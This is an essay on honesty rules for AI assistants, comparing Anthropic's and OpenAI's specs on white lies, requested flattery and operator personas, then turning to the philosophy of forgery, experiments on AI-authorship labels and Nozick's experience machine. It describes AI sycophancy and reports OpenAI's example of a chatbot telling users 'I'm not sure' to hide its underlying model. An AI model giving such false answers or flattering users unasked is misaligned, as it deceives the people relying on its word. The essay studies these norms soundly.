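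Their definition of deception is more awkward because it covers only false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening." Both conditions must hold, so the surprise party doesn't count, since the guest would have consented. Many white lies about gifts might not count for the same reason. If this definition were the only rule, a model could excuse much flattery by guessing that the user wouldn't mind. The separate ban on sincere falsehoods rules this out, because the friend who says "quiet dinner" is still lying even if the guest would have consented.

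A request can fall outside the honesty norms and still be unacceptable. For Askell and Carlsmith, whether Claude should help someone deceive a third person depends on its other principles, mainly avoiding harm. They also hold Claude to a lower standard for what a user explicitly requests than for what it does on its own initiative, so it has more latitude to flatter a user who asks for flattery than to volunteer it.

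Companies that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can't ask for the same lies on a user's behalf. An operator may give Claude another name and personality and have it avoid confirming which model it is. But Claude should never directly deny being Claude, and an operator can't make it claim to be human to someone who directly and sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them.

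### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement, organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty here means that a model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. The German news site KIberblick points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the document describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully match it.

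*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revision that applies directly to the novelist. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, the model should consider how the user might react to relevant information or more time to think, and raise this when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. An assistant would break this rule if it quietly replaced the requested praise with criticism, on the theory that every writer secretly wants to improve. How much a predicted later preference should count in training is a separate question.

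The detailed rules on lying are clearest in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which gave every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody could override root rules. A user could override a "user-level" rule only by saying so explicitly, while context alone could override a "guideline". For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to cancel the guideline against swearing. The rules against lying and sycophancy were both user-level, so a user could switch them off by asking outright, but the model was not allowed to infer from her mood that she wanted them off.

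That version also prohibited white lies by default. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI counts "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation. In another, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI treats this as a suspended context, without using the term, and says the model should supply the statistics because it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

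Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. However, Mowshowitz lists sycophancy and lying among the topics that are new or important in the revision, so the 2025 wording is only a guide to the current rules.

| Falsehood | Anthropic | OpenAI, October 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A white lie nobody asked for | No | No, by default |
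| A line in a role-play or satire | Yes | Yes |
| Praise the user asked for and knows is insincere | Yes, as a performative assertion | Yes, if the request is explicit |
| A false answer that a business orders the model to give its users | Not if it could deceive them | Yes, though it may break OpenAI's usage policies |

The companies differ most over false answers ordered by a business. OpenAI described a chatbot called Fred, built on its GPT-4 model, whose developer doesn't want users to know this. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the model may answer "I'm not sure." The user hasn't agreed to this and has no sign in the conversation that the answer may be untrue. Askell and Carlsmith allow a similar persona, but they would have Claude avoid the question instead of giving a false answer. So in OpenAI's 2025 version, an instruction from someone with enough authority excused a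 falsehood, while for Anthropic the listener must know about it and consent. A user who asks for flattery both gives the instruction and hears the falsehood, so both approaches excuse it.

### A poet who asks twice

Suppose a poet pastes in a poem and writes, "I know this is weak. Tell me it's brilliant. I won't believe you, I just want to hear it." The assistant tells her it's brilliant. She thanks it and then asks whether the poem is good.

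The praise is performative, because the poet asked for it plainly and both she and the assistant know that it isn't the assistant's own view. Neither company's honesty rules forbid it. It is less clear whether the assistant should give it. Askell and Carlsmith warn against empty validation and say that helpfulness doesn't mean pleasing the user. But they seem to have in mind a model that flatters people who want a real opinion, and the poet has said that she doesn't want one. They also suggest that Claude may add a caveat when it writes a persuasive essay, and it could add a short one here.

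The poet's question "but is it good?" is almost certainly sincere. The word "but" sets it against the praise, and she would have little reason to ask if she only wanted more praise. In Askell and Carlsmith's tarot example, Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, partly because the user can always ask directly what Claude thinks of tarot. That excuses the explanation only if Claude answers the direct question honestly. Similarly, the poet can safely enjoy the false praise because she can get an honest opinion whenever she asks for one.

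So the assistant should now say what it thinks of the poem, though it can do so kindly. In an example from Askell and Carlsmith, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can choose what to emphasize. With the poem, the assistant might start with the one image that works. It shouldn't be vague, because Askell and Carlsmith treat a deliberately noncommittal answer, given to placate someone, as dishonest in itself.

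OpenAI's 2025 rules lead to the same answer. OpenAI told models to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies when it is hard to tell a follow-up question from a change of subject. Taken alone, that favours calling the poem brilliant again. But a user can override the rule against lying only explicitly, and she explicitly asked for one piece of praise, not for false answers to later questions. The default against sycophancy therefore applies to her later question. In OpenAI's example of that default, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and warm praise that fails to mention its irregular syllable count is a violation.

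The published rules are less helpful in some versions of the case. She might still be playing, and mean "but is it good?" as a cue for the assistant to insist that it is. The assistant could ask whether she wants an honest opinion, but it would have to ask this about good poems too. If it asked only when it disliked a poem, and otherwise just said yes, the question would reveal its opinion.

She might also have said in advance, "Tell me it's brilliant, and if I ask whether it's good, say yes." This explicit request covers the later question, so under the 2025 rules the assistant could apparently keep saying yes. For Anthropic, it depends on whether both sides still know that the answer is a performance. They probably do a minute later, but by the next morning she may have forgotten how the conversation began. She may also have changed her mind, and an anxious tone would be some evidence of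 that. Shiffrin's reasons for protecting sincere speech favour leaving her a way to get a sincere answer, such as a phrase she can use when she really wants one.

Saved settings raise a similar problem. OpenAI committed, for products such as ChatGPT, to never letting customization or personalization override a rule above the guideline level, and Mowshowitz reports that this group of commitments is unchanged. A poet can override the rule on sycophancy by typing her request into the chat. If she puts "always praise my poems" in her settings, it could count as an explicit instruction, which would override the rule, or as customization, which would not.

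Finally, the rules assume that the assistant has an opinion of the poem. Every definition of lying above refers to what the speaker believes, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. In practice, a developer can treat the model's response to a neutral request for a critique of the same poem as its opinion. If the model calls the poem weak in that critique but tells her it is good, it has failed to be candid with her, whether or not it has beliefs.

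If a poet says "tell me it's brilliant" about a weak poem, a rater who prefers the warmer reply is judging a performance that the poet asked for. If the poet then asks "but is it good?" and the same rater prefers "yes, it's brilliant", the rater is preferring a lie. The two ratings may look much alike in the training data, and only the poet's messages in the prompt show the difference.

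## Why origin matters: forgeries and machine-made works

A reader who prefers a machine-written "lost letter" to a dead poet's real ones is not deceived, because she knows where it came from. The letter may still lack something, and philosophers of art have argued since the 1960s about what that could be, mostly using forged paintings as examples.

The most famous forger is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics dismissed after the First World War. He decided to fool them with a fake Vermeer. Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes how van Meegeren painted with badger-hair brushes, crushed his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases and worked out how to make new paint crack like old paint. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it Vermeer's masterpiece and "every inch a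 Vermeer". Van Meegeren had meant to reveal the trick, but forgery was so profitable that he went on to forge more than a dozen old masters.

One of van Meegeren's fake Vermeers reached Hermann Göring. After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he said in his defense that he had painted it himself. To prove it, he painted another "Vermeer" under police guard, according to the website Essential Vermeer. Some critics still refused to believe him, but tests on the lead and radium in the paint later confirmed his story. The confession made him something of a national hero, according to a review of a biography in The Art Newspaper (2006).

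People stopped admiring the *Emmaus* when he confessed, although its shapes and colours were the same ones they had loved in 1937. The novelist Arthur Koestler thought this was snobbery or confusion. He argued that if you can't tell a forgery from an original, its origin has nothing to do with its beauty.

### Originality and learning to look

Alfred Lessing half agreed with Koestler. In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), he accepted that a forgery is just as beautiful after it is exposed, but said that its fault is a lack of originality. A picture can be good to look at and still add nothing to the art of its time. Van Meegeren didn't copy any existing picture, but he painted in a manner Vermeer had developed nearly three centuries earlier. For Lessing, this gap between the style and the date deprives a forgery of artistic integrity.

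In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) gives two counterexamples to the view that unoriginality makes a work a forgery. If Georges Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as Picasso's, he would have been a forger, even though his style was up to date. The artists Komar and Melamid have worked in old styles to comment on art history, but that doesn't make them forgers. Many honest paintings also add nothing new, so unoriginality can make a forgery unimportant but can't distinguish it from honest work.

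Nelson Goodman started from a different case in *Languages of Art* (1968). You have two pictures in front of you and know from laboratory tests that one is a forgery, but you can't see any difference. Goodman argued that there is still an aesthetic difference between them for you now, and gave three reasons, which Allesøe (2018) quotes in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*. Knowing that one is a forgery is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see. It also means that looking at the pictures now is practice for seeing that difference, and it changes how you should look at each picture today.

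Goodman could also explain why the experts of 1937 missed what an ordinary visitor can now see. They had only one unfamiliar picture to compare with the accepted Vermeers. Once they accepted it, it became one of the examples they used to judge other pictures, which made the next forgery easier to accept. Dutton thinks some of the later forgeries were so bad that it is hard to see how they fooled anyone. After van Meegeren confessed, scholars could remove all the forgeries from the Vermeer group and study them together as his work.

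However, Goodman did not claim that a forgery is worse than an original. Allesøe objects that the argument may not be about art. Learning to sort pictures by painter is an archivist's skill, and Goodman doesn't explain why that skill should affect a picture's worth.

### Categories and achievements

Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) gives a reason why origin might matter. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes *guernicas*, reliefs that have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall in different ways, some rolling and some jagged. Picasso's picture looks violent to us because we compare it with other paintings, which are all flat. People in that society would compare it with other guernicas, notice mainly its flatness, and perhaps find it cold or lifeless. So the qualities people find in a work depend on the category in which they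 view it. Walton adds that some categories are correct, partly because the artist meant the work to belong to them and the artist's society recognised them.

The *Emmaus* changes in this way when we date it to the 1930s instead of the seventeenth century. Irvin points out that its deep-set, hollow eyes resemble photographs of 1930s celebrities, which probably helped it to please viewers in 1937. Those eyes would be a startling departure from the taste of the time if Vermeer had painted them, but they follow the fashion of the 1930s.

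Mark Sagoff went further and denied that anyone can compare a Vermeer with a forged one. He thought calling them both skilful is like calling both a portrait and a jailbreak skilful. Irvin replies that critics make such comparisons all the time, and that this is fair because Vermeer and van Meegeren were both making paintings. Critics say, for example, that the hands van Meegeren painted are limp and that the light in his paintings comes from inconsistent directions.

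Dutton argues that people need to know where a work came from because they are admiring what somebody did, and he objects to forgeries because they misrepresent that achievement. He imagines a listener who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend mentions that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers speeded it up. The sound is the same, but the listener had been admiring what they thought the pianist could play. Dutton considers every work of art a performance in this sense, an answer to a problem that we must know to judge the work properly. The pink robe and blue-grey cloak of a Renaissance Madonna make a pleasant contrast, but the painter deserves more credit once we know that convention required a red robe and a blue cloak.

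So a false name isn't always the main problem. A musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed in advance has cheated his audience, even though he wrote every note. And we wouldn't need to reappraise some of Keats's stanzas much if Shelley turned out to have written them.

Irvin doubts that the difficulty of making a work always affects how good it is. She imagines a painter with failing sight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the rest of the canvas. If two parts of the painting clash, we may blame the painter less once we know why, but the clash is still a flaw.

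Her own complaint about forgery is that people who trust a forged picture form wrong ideas about who could do what, and when, and then use those ideas to judge other works. Van Meegeren, for example, forged works by Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch as well as Vermeer, so until he confessed, scholars could find false resemblances between Vermeer and the other two.

### Contact with the past

Carolyn Korsmeyer thinks a forgery fails to put us in touch with its supposed maker. A genuine old object can give people a thrill that a replica doesn't. She explains this by a feeling that touch passes something on, so that anyone who touches the object joins a chain leading back to its maker. No such chain connects van Meegeren's forgeries to Vermeer. But van Meegeren painted on old canvases, so a visitor who touched one would still be touching something old, which means age alone can't be what people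 miss.

Matthes (2017), in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*, makes a related objection. Lincoln's socks were at least as close to Lincoln as the Gettysburg Address, but they would hardly draw the same crowds. People must therefore care about what happened in the past as well as who touched an object.

Matthes also argues that reproductions can give people a real experience of history. A museum in Vermont lets visitors hear what the local wildlife would have sounded like at different times. The recordings are modern, but they include only animals that the evidence suggests were there. A machine-written letter could meet a similar standard if it kept to what scholars know of the poet's life and opinions, but not if it invented a love affair.

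### Once the forgery is labelled

These arguments mostly concern forgeries that fool people. The reader of the lost letter knows that a machine wrote it, which answers some but not all of the objections.

| Argument | What remains of it under an open label |
|---|---|
| Lessing, on originality | The work still adds little to the art of its time, unless the imitation is itself a new idea |
| Goodman, on learning to look | Nothing. Viewers need the label in order to start learning |
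| Walton, on categories | People can now view the work in its correct category, where it may be less impressive |
| Dutton, on achievement | Nobody misrepresents the achievement, but it is still a different one |
| Irvin, on wrong ideas about art | The harm stops and scholars can learn from the forgery, as long as the label stays with it |
| Korsmeyer, on contact | All of it |

The surviving objections are reasons the reader might value her letter less than a real one, but not reasons to refuse it to her. Dutton thought van Meegeren's actual achievement, imitating seventeenth-century painting effectively in the twentieth, was far from negligible. He also expected that if speeded-up recordings became normal, listeners would learn to praise the engineers. Readers might similarly come to admire whoever built a language model or thought of an inventive request.

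People may find it harder to admire something that took little effort. When Dutton presented an early draft of his paper, Walton remarked that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy. A language model can write a sonnet in seconds, and a reader who knows this may be less impressed for the same reason. But she may not mind. People enjoy the shape of driftwood even though nobody made it, and someone who wants a rhyme for a birthday card may care only that it's funny.

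Labelling a fabrication does less to answer Korsmeyer's objection than the others, but that objection also applies least to text. A printed edition of the poet's real letters was never in physical contact with the poet either. If the reader still values those letters more, it's probably because the poet meant the words and sent them to someone. Whether contact with something real also makes the reader's life go better is a separate question.

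### Experiments on copies and AI labels

A developer needs to know whether people value origin, as well as whether they should. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value an original more than an identical copy. Participants considered hypothetical cases in which someone duplicated an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. The researchers varied the object and the circumstances in which the original and the duplicate were made.

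The results supported two explanations, which are close to Dutton's and Korsmeyer's. People valued the original as a unique creative act and for its physical contact with the artist. The Psychologist points out that even a perfect copy lacks both. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even magical thinking about such contact need not lead people to wrong judgments about art. The experiments are only a partial guide to machine-made writing, because a machine-made story, like the *Emmaus*, is usually a new work with no original.

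Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans provide much more evidence about new works. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. ChatGPT wrote most of the poems and stories. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the piece they read, and told others that a person had. On average, the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

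The researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the narrator and the characters, giving the AI a name and a gender, and describing it as a tool that people use, but nothing worked reliably. In one experiment the penalty grew when they made the AI seem more human, but two follow-ups failed to repeat this. The penalty also appeared with five prize-winning stories, presumably written without much help from AI. It was almost the same whether people heard that an AI had written the story or that a person had used AI to write it. The first label lowered the story's appeal score by an estimated 0.393 and the second by 0.390.

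In every experiment that measured authenticity, people judged the work less authentic when it was labelled as AI-made, and statistically controlling for perceived authenticity removed the label's effect. This agrees with the philosophers who think people want something genuine. But "less authentic" may mean little more than "made by a machine", in which case the adjustment doesn't explain much.

"Penalty" may also be the wrong word, because these experiments compared an AI label with a human one, and people might have rated work lower for the AI label or higher for the human one. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, could distinguish these effects because some of their participants saw no labels. They had ten professional writers and ChatGPT produce short advertisements and campaign messages. People rated a professional's text higher when they knew that a professional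 had written it, but knowing that AI was involved did not change their ratings. Even then, they rated the texts that ChatGPT wrote or finished at least as highly as the professionals' own. Dutton would probably say that the readers were crediting the writers with an achievement.

A label can lower people's opinion of an author without lowering their opinion of the text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people judged human-written news, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes that were labelled as the work of a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. When the label mentioned AI, people were less satisfied and thought the creator less qualified, but they found the text just as original, trustworthy and well presented.

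People may care more about the author when a message is supposed to show sympathy. Zhang and Gosline describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2022) with consoling emails. People had written all of the emails, but the experimenters said that some senders had used AI, and recipients reacted badly to those senders. A consoling email is partly evidence that a friend took the trouble to write it, and that evidence is weaker if the friend used AI, however good the words are. An assistant that comforts a user directly doesn't pretend to be her friend, so she has less reason to feel cheated, though its message still isn't evidence that a friend took any trouble.

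Origin seems to matter less for answers to everyday questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people made 3,206 choices between a human's and a chatbot's answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. About half of the participants could see where each answer came from, and they chose the human answer slightly more often than those who could not. Disclosure multiplied the odds of choosing the human answer by about 1.12 (0.109 in log-odds).

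Disclosure had a small effect on people's choices, at most about 2.7 percentage points. That limit is 0.109/4, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steepest at 50%, where its slope is 1/4. People mostly chose the chatbot with or without disclosure, perhaps partly because its answers were longer.

Even this shift could be due to chance. The reported standard error, 0.051, makes the effect look significant, but the calculation grouped participants only by gender, and a few large groups are too few for that method to be reliable. We can find a minimum for the standard error by treating all n choices as independent and splitting them equally between the two conditions. If p is the share of human answers, each condition adds 1/((n/2) × p(1 − p)) to the variance. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, each adds at least 8/n:

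standard error ≥ √(16/n) = √(16/3,206) ≈ 0.071

The effect is then about 1.5 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Each person also made several choices, which probably makes the true uncertainty larger. So the study is good evidence that people like chatbot answers, but weak evidence that they like the answers less once they know the source.

### Whether people pay for origin

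The experiment most like the van Meegeren case is in Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025). They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and showed it to 654 people. Everyone read a short biography of Brown and was told that the story was representative of his writing. Half were told nothing more, so they had good reason to think Brown had written it and were, in effect, reading a forgery. The others were told that ChatGPT had written it.

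The story stopped in the middle, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would type, to read the ending. The experimenters then drew an amount at random, and anyone whose limit was at least that high got the ending in exchange for the drawn amount. People do best by stating their true limit, because a lower answer may lose them the ending at an amount they would have accepted, and a higher one may make them give up more than the ending is worth to them.

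People who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of quality. The biggest drops were in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered only 0.2 cents less (1.1%) and 0.04 fewer minutes of typing (1.7%), and they spent about 2% less time reading. None of these last three differences was statistically significant.

Participants also said whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author, human or AI, had written the story. About 37% said they would have paid more for a human story, mostly because they find human writing more meaningful. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about the same amount.

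The experiment can't show that the label lowered ratings without also lowering what people would pay. Abel and Johnson also report that people offered 4.8 cents more for each standard deviation increase in their rating of the story. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by only about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The reported difference in offers and its p-value of 0.86 imply a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the label could have reduced offers by the predicted 1.3 cents without the experiment detecting it.

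Someone who is halfway through a story may also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Asking people which of two books they would start might better test how much origin matters to them. In one experiment, Raj, Berg and Seamans asked 864 people whether they would give up ten cents to read another piece by the same kind of author. The AI label had no significant effect on that choice, but it had no clear overall effect on the story's appeal in that experiment either.

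Ratings and payments may measure different things, since people can disapprove of how a story was made and still want to finish it. A developer would miss that disapproval by looking only at time spent reading, and might overestimate its effect on what people do by looking only at ratings.

### What the ratings leave out

The evidence is fairly strong that people value the origin of creative writing, although the effect on their ratings is modest. If raters don't know where a work came from, their ratings leave out something they care about. Telling them may do little to fix this in preference training, because the two answers being compared usually both come from a model.

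Say a reader takes c points off anything she knows a machine wrote. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the deduction cancels, however large it is:

(r(A) − c) − (r(B) − c) = r(A) − r(B)

Her choices can show which of two machine-written letters she prefers, but not whether she would rather have read a real one. To find that out, a developer would have to offer her the poet's real letters as well.

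The deduction may not cancel if one answer draws more attention to its origin than the other. Suppose two versions of the lost letter are identical, except that one begins with a note that it is an imitation. If the note spoils the mood, she may choose the version without it, even though she knows a machine wrote both. This does her little harm, because she asked for the letter, but a friend she forwards it to could mistake it for a real one.

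## Whether a chosen illusion can be good for the person who chooses it

Pleasure helps to make a life go well. If nothing else did, a fabrication that pleased its user and caused no later pain would be good for her. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most famous argument against the view that only pleasure matters. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes on your head. You choose the next two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you don't know that you are in a tank. Other people can plug in as well, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

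Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. Finally, we want to stay open to contact with something deeper than a world made by people.

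A better machine might meet some of these objections. Nozick imagines a "transformation machine" that turns you into any sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine" that produces in the world any effects you would have produced. He finds both disturbing too, because he thinks they live our lives for us.

Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 and added a case that involves no technology. An artist is proud of his work, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it and laugh at him behind his back. His wife and children deceive him in similar ways, and he never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our children, however happy it felt. The artist wants people to admire his work, and he is happy only because he thinks they do.

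### Three theories of a good life

Philosophers use *wellbeing* for how well a life goes for the person living it, not how moral or useful it is. *Hedonism* holds that only pleasure and pain affect wellbeing in themselves. *Desire-satisfaction theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she learns that she got it. *Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they don't want or enjoy them.

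The case of the deceived artist shows how hedonism differs from desire theories and objective list theories. For a hedonist, his life is as good as that of an equally happy artist whose admirers are sincere. On a desire theory, he is worse off because he wanted real admiration and didn't get it. On an objective list theory, his life can also be worse because it lacks real friendship.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a careful version of the argument that philosophers have drawn from the machine. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

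1. A life in the machine would feel much better than a life outside it.
2. Even when they set aside their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer a life outside.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves.
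6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Only an inference to the best explanation can take the argument from what people prefer to what is good for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people value wealth, but that doesn't make it a mistake not to value it.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks Nozick never meant to argue from people's choices. On this reading, Nozick asks "would you plug in?" only to help readers see directly that plugging in would not be best for them. He then concludes that hedonism is false, because it implies that plugging in would be best. Nozick's later writing supports this reading, since he says there that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it".

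That remark is also a problem for desire theories. A few people would happily plug in, and a desire theory seems to imply that the machine is best for them. Bramble finds this hard to believe. When we meet such people, we tend to think they are mistaken about more than their own preferences.

### A user who remembers

The novelist who asks an assistant to call her weak draft wonderful differs from everyone in these examples because she knows the praise is false while she enjoys it. Nozick's machine has to erase its users' memory of plugging in, since otherwise they couldn't take pride in novels they hadn't written. Nothing is hidden from the novelist, so any pleasure she gets can't depend on believing the praise.

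The novelist could be enjoying the warm words themselves, as people enjoy a love song addressed to nobody in particular. Fred Feldman's *truth-adjusted hedonism*, which Bramble describes, gives more weight to pleasure taken in something true. It would give less weight to the artist's pleasure in being admired, because nobody admires him, but it might give full weight to the novelist's pleasure in reading a kind sentence, because the sentence really is on her screen.

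Her choice may also be good for her according to desire theories, depending on what she wants. If she wants to hear that the draft is wonderful, the assistant's praise fully satisfies that desire. If she wants to have written a wonderful draft, the praise doesn't satisfy that desire and could harm her by making her less inclined to revise. This distinction matters more for someone who talks every night to a companion chatbot. A program can satisfy a wish to hear loving words, but probably not a wish to be loved, unless it has feelings that we have no good way of detecting.

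The novelist's request also does her little harm by the standards of an objective list, because she keeps her true beliefs about the draft and the praise takes only a few minutes a day. Nozick said in 1989 that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses", but he objected to spending the rest of one's life on it. His first reason for refusing still applies to a knowing user who overdoes it, because someone who spends all her evenings reading praise isn't writing. His second applies less well, since she still has a character and might be brave or witty about her bad draft. The third would count equally against novels and films, which are also man-made worlds.

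So people's refusal of the machine can't show that the novelist is making a mistake. But if they refuse it because they value reality, their refusal could still show that she gives up something valuable when she moves from truth towards illusion.

### Asking people who are already inside

People might refuse simply because they dislike changing what they have. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about one in ten swapped when given the chance, although about half should have preferred the other gift. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Almost everyone who reads about Nozick's machine believes they are living in reality, so status quo bias and a love of reality would both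 lead them to refuse it.

Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the case. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the experiment, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave undergraduates different versions of this story. In one, they learned nothing about their real lives. In another, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and in a third, multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

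In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers made a further change by asking students to advise a stranger, since people choosing for somebody else have less reason to cling to their own lives. The stranger, Boris, had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and had enjoyed the machine far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland gave online workers a version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality.

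| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in to Nozick's machine (tested by Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | about 24 students | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | about 24 students | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who would be happier in the machine (Weijers) | about 80 students | 45% |
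| Advise Boris, who would be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 90% |

The fall from 84% to 54% suggests that people's choices depend a good deal on which side they start on, which wouldn't happen if they cared only about reality. But Rowland points out that De Brigard's version makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias is still present and now favours the machine. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, taking the midpoint of the two results roughly cancels it, giving 69% for reality. The estimate is crude because the two groups came from different universities and De Brigard's story didn't say whether reality would be more or less pleasant. With 24 students in a group, the margin of error is also about 20 points either way.

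The small groups weaken another of De Brigard's results. Among students given an extra sentence saying that life outside would be nothing like the life they had known, 59% wanted to stay in the machine, compared with 46% of those not given it. That difference could easily be chance.

Basil Smith ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries, with more emphasis on having to start life again after leaving the machine. This time 71% chose to stay. Smith doesn't think they were biased, because leaving would mean losing every person and place they knew, and it's reasonable to want to keep those.

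Weijers's story about Boris deals with some of these problems by giving him no single status quo. In that version, 55% favored the machine, which isn't clearly different from an even split. In an earlier run, 124 students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% chose it, far more than the 16% who would plug in to Nozick's version.

However, most of the shift came from other changes. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers breaks it into three steps. Cleaning up the story while still asking people about themselves raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality added 12 more. Only the last step directly balances the status quo, although asking about a stranger was also meant to help. The first step probably worked because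 Nozick's original story leaves readers with irrelevant worries. Of the students who refused his machine, 34% gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might fail.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr tested in 2018 whether philosophers follow the rules of the case better than other people, by giving both groups several versions of it. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story. One philosopher, for example, wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. So philosophers can't easily dismiss the other surveys by saying that non-philosophers misunderstood the question.

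People are also more willing when the technology is less drastic. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they see, so their willingness to take it is weak evidence about whether they would give up reality. The encyclopedia treats it as a separate thought experiment for this reason. The pill is also a closer match for the novelist's case, because she keeps her real surroundings and wants to feel better than they warrant.

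### Whether people want reality or each other

Weijers later tried to find out what people were afraid of losing. In the 2019 surveys, he asked 140 American online workers to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of all their favourite people. Asked to consider only what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He gave another 101 people the same scenario but added that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and could no longer be reached. In that group, 68% said they should accept.

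Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But Nozick could argue that part of the result supports him. Someone who stays out of the machine to be with her real friends is refusing to exchange them for imitations, even imitations that would feel better, and this is one way of valuing contact with reality. The second survey is harder for him to explain, because once the friends were gone, most people preferred imitations of them to a real life without them.

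Existing virtual worlds give some support to Weijers's reading. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) discusses Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. They know that the houses and beaches are simulated, but many of the people they meet are real, so Second Life lacks much of what makes Nozick's machine disturbing.

### Two lives that feel exactly the same

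Answers to surveys about plugging into an experience machine reflect a mix of motives, including fear of change, distrust of technology and loyalty to friends. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, therefore compares two lives instead of asking what anyone would choose. The lives feel exactly the same from birth to death, but one person lives in the real world and the other in a machine. If the first life is better for the person living it, hedonism is false, because both contain the same pleasures and pains. Neither person faces a change, so status quo bias doesn't affect the comparison. Lin claims only that this gives us some reason to reject hedonism.

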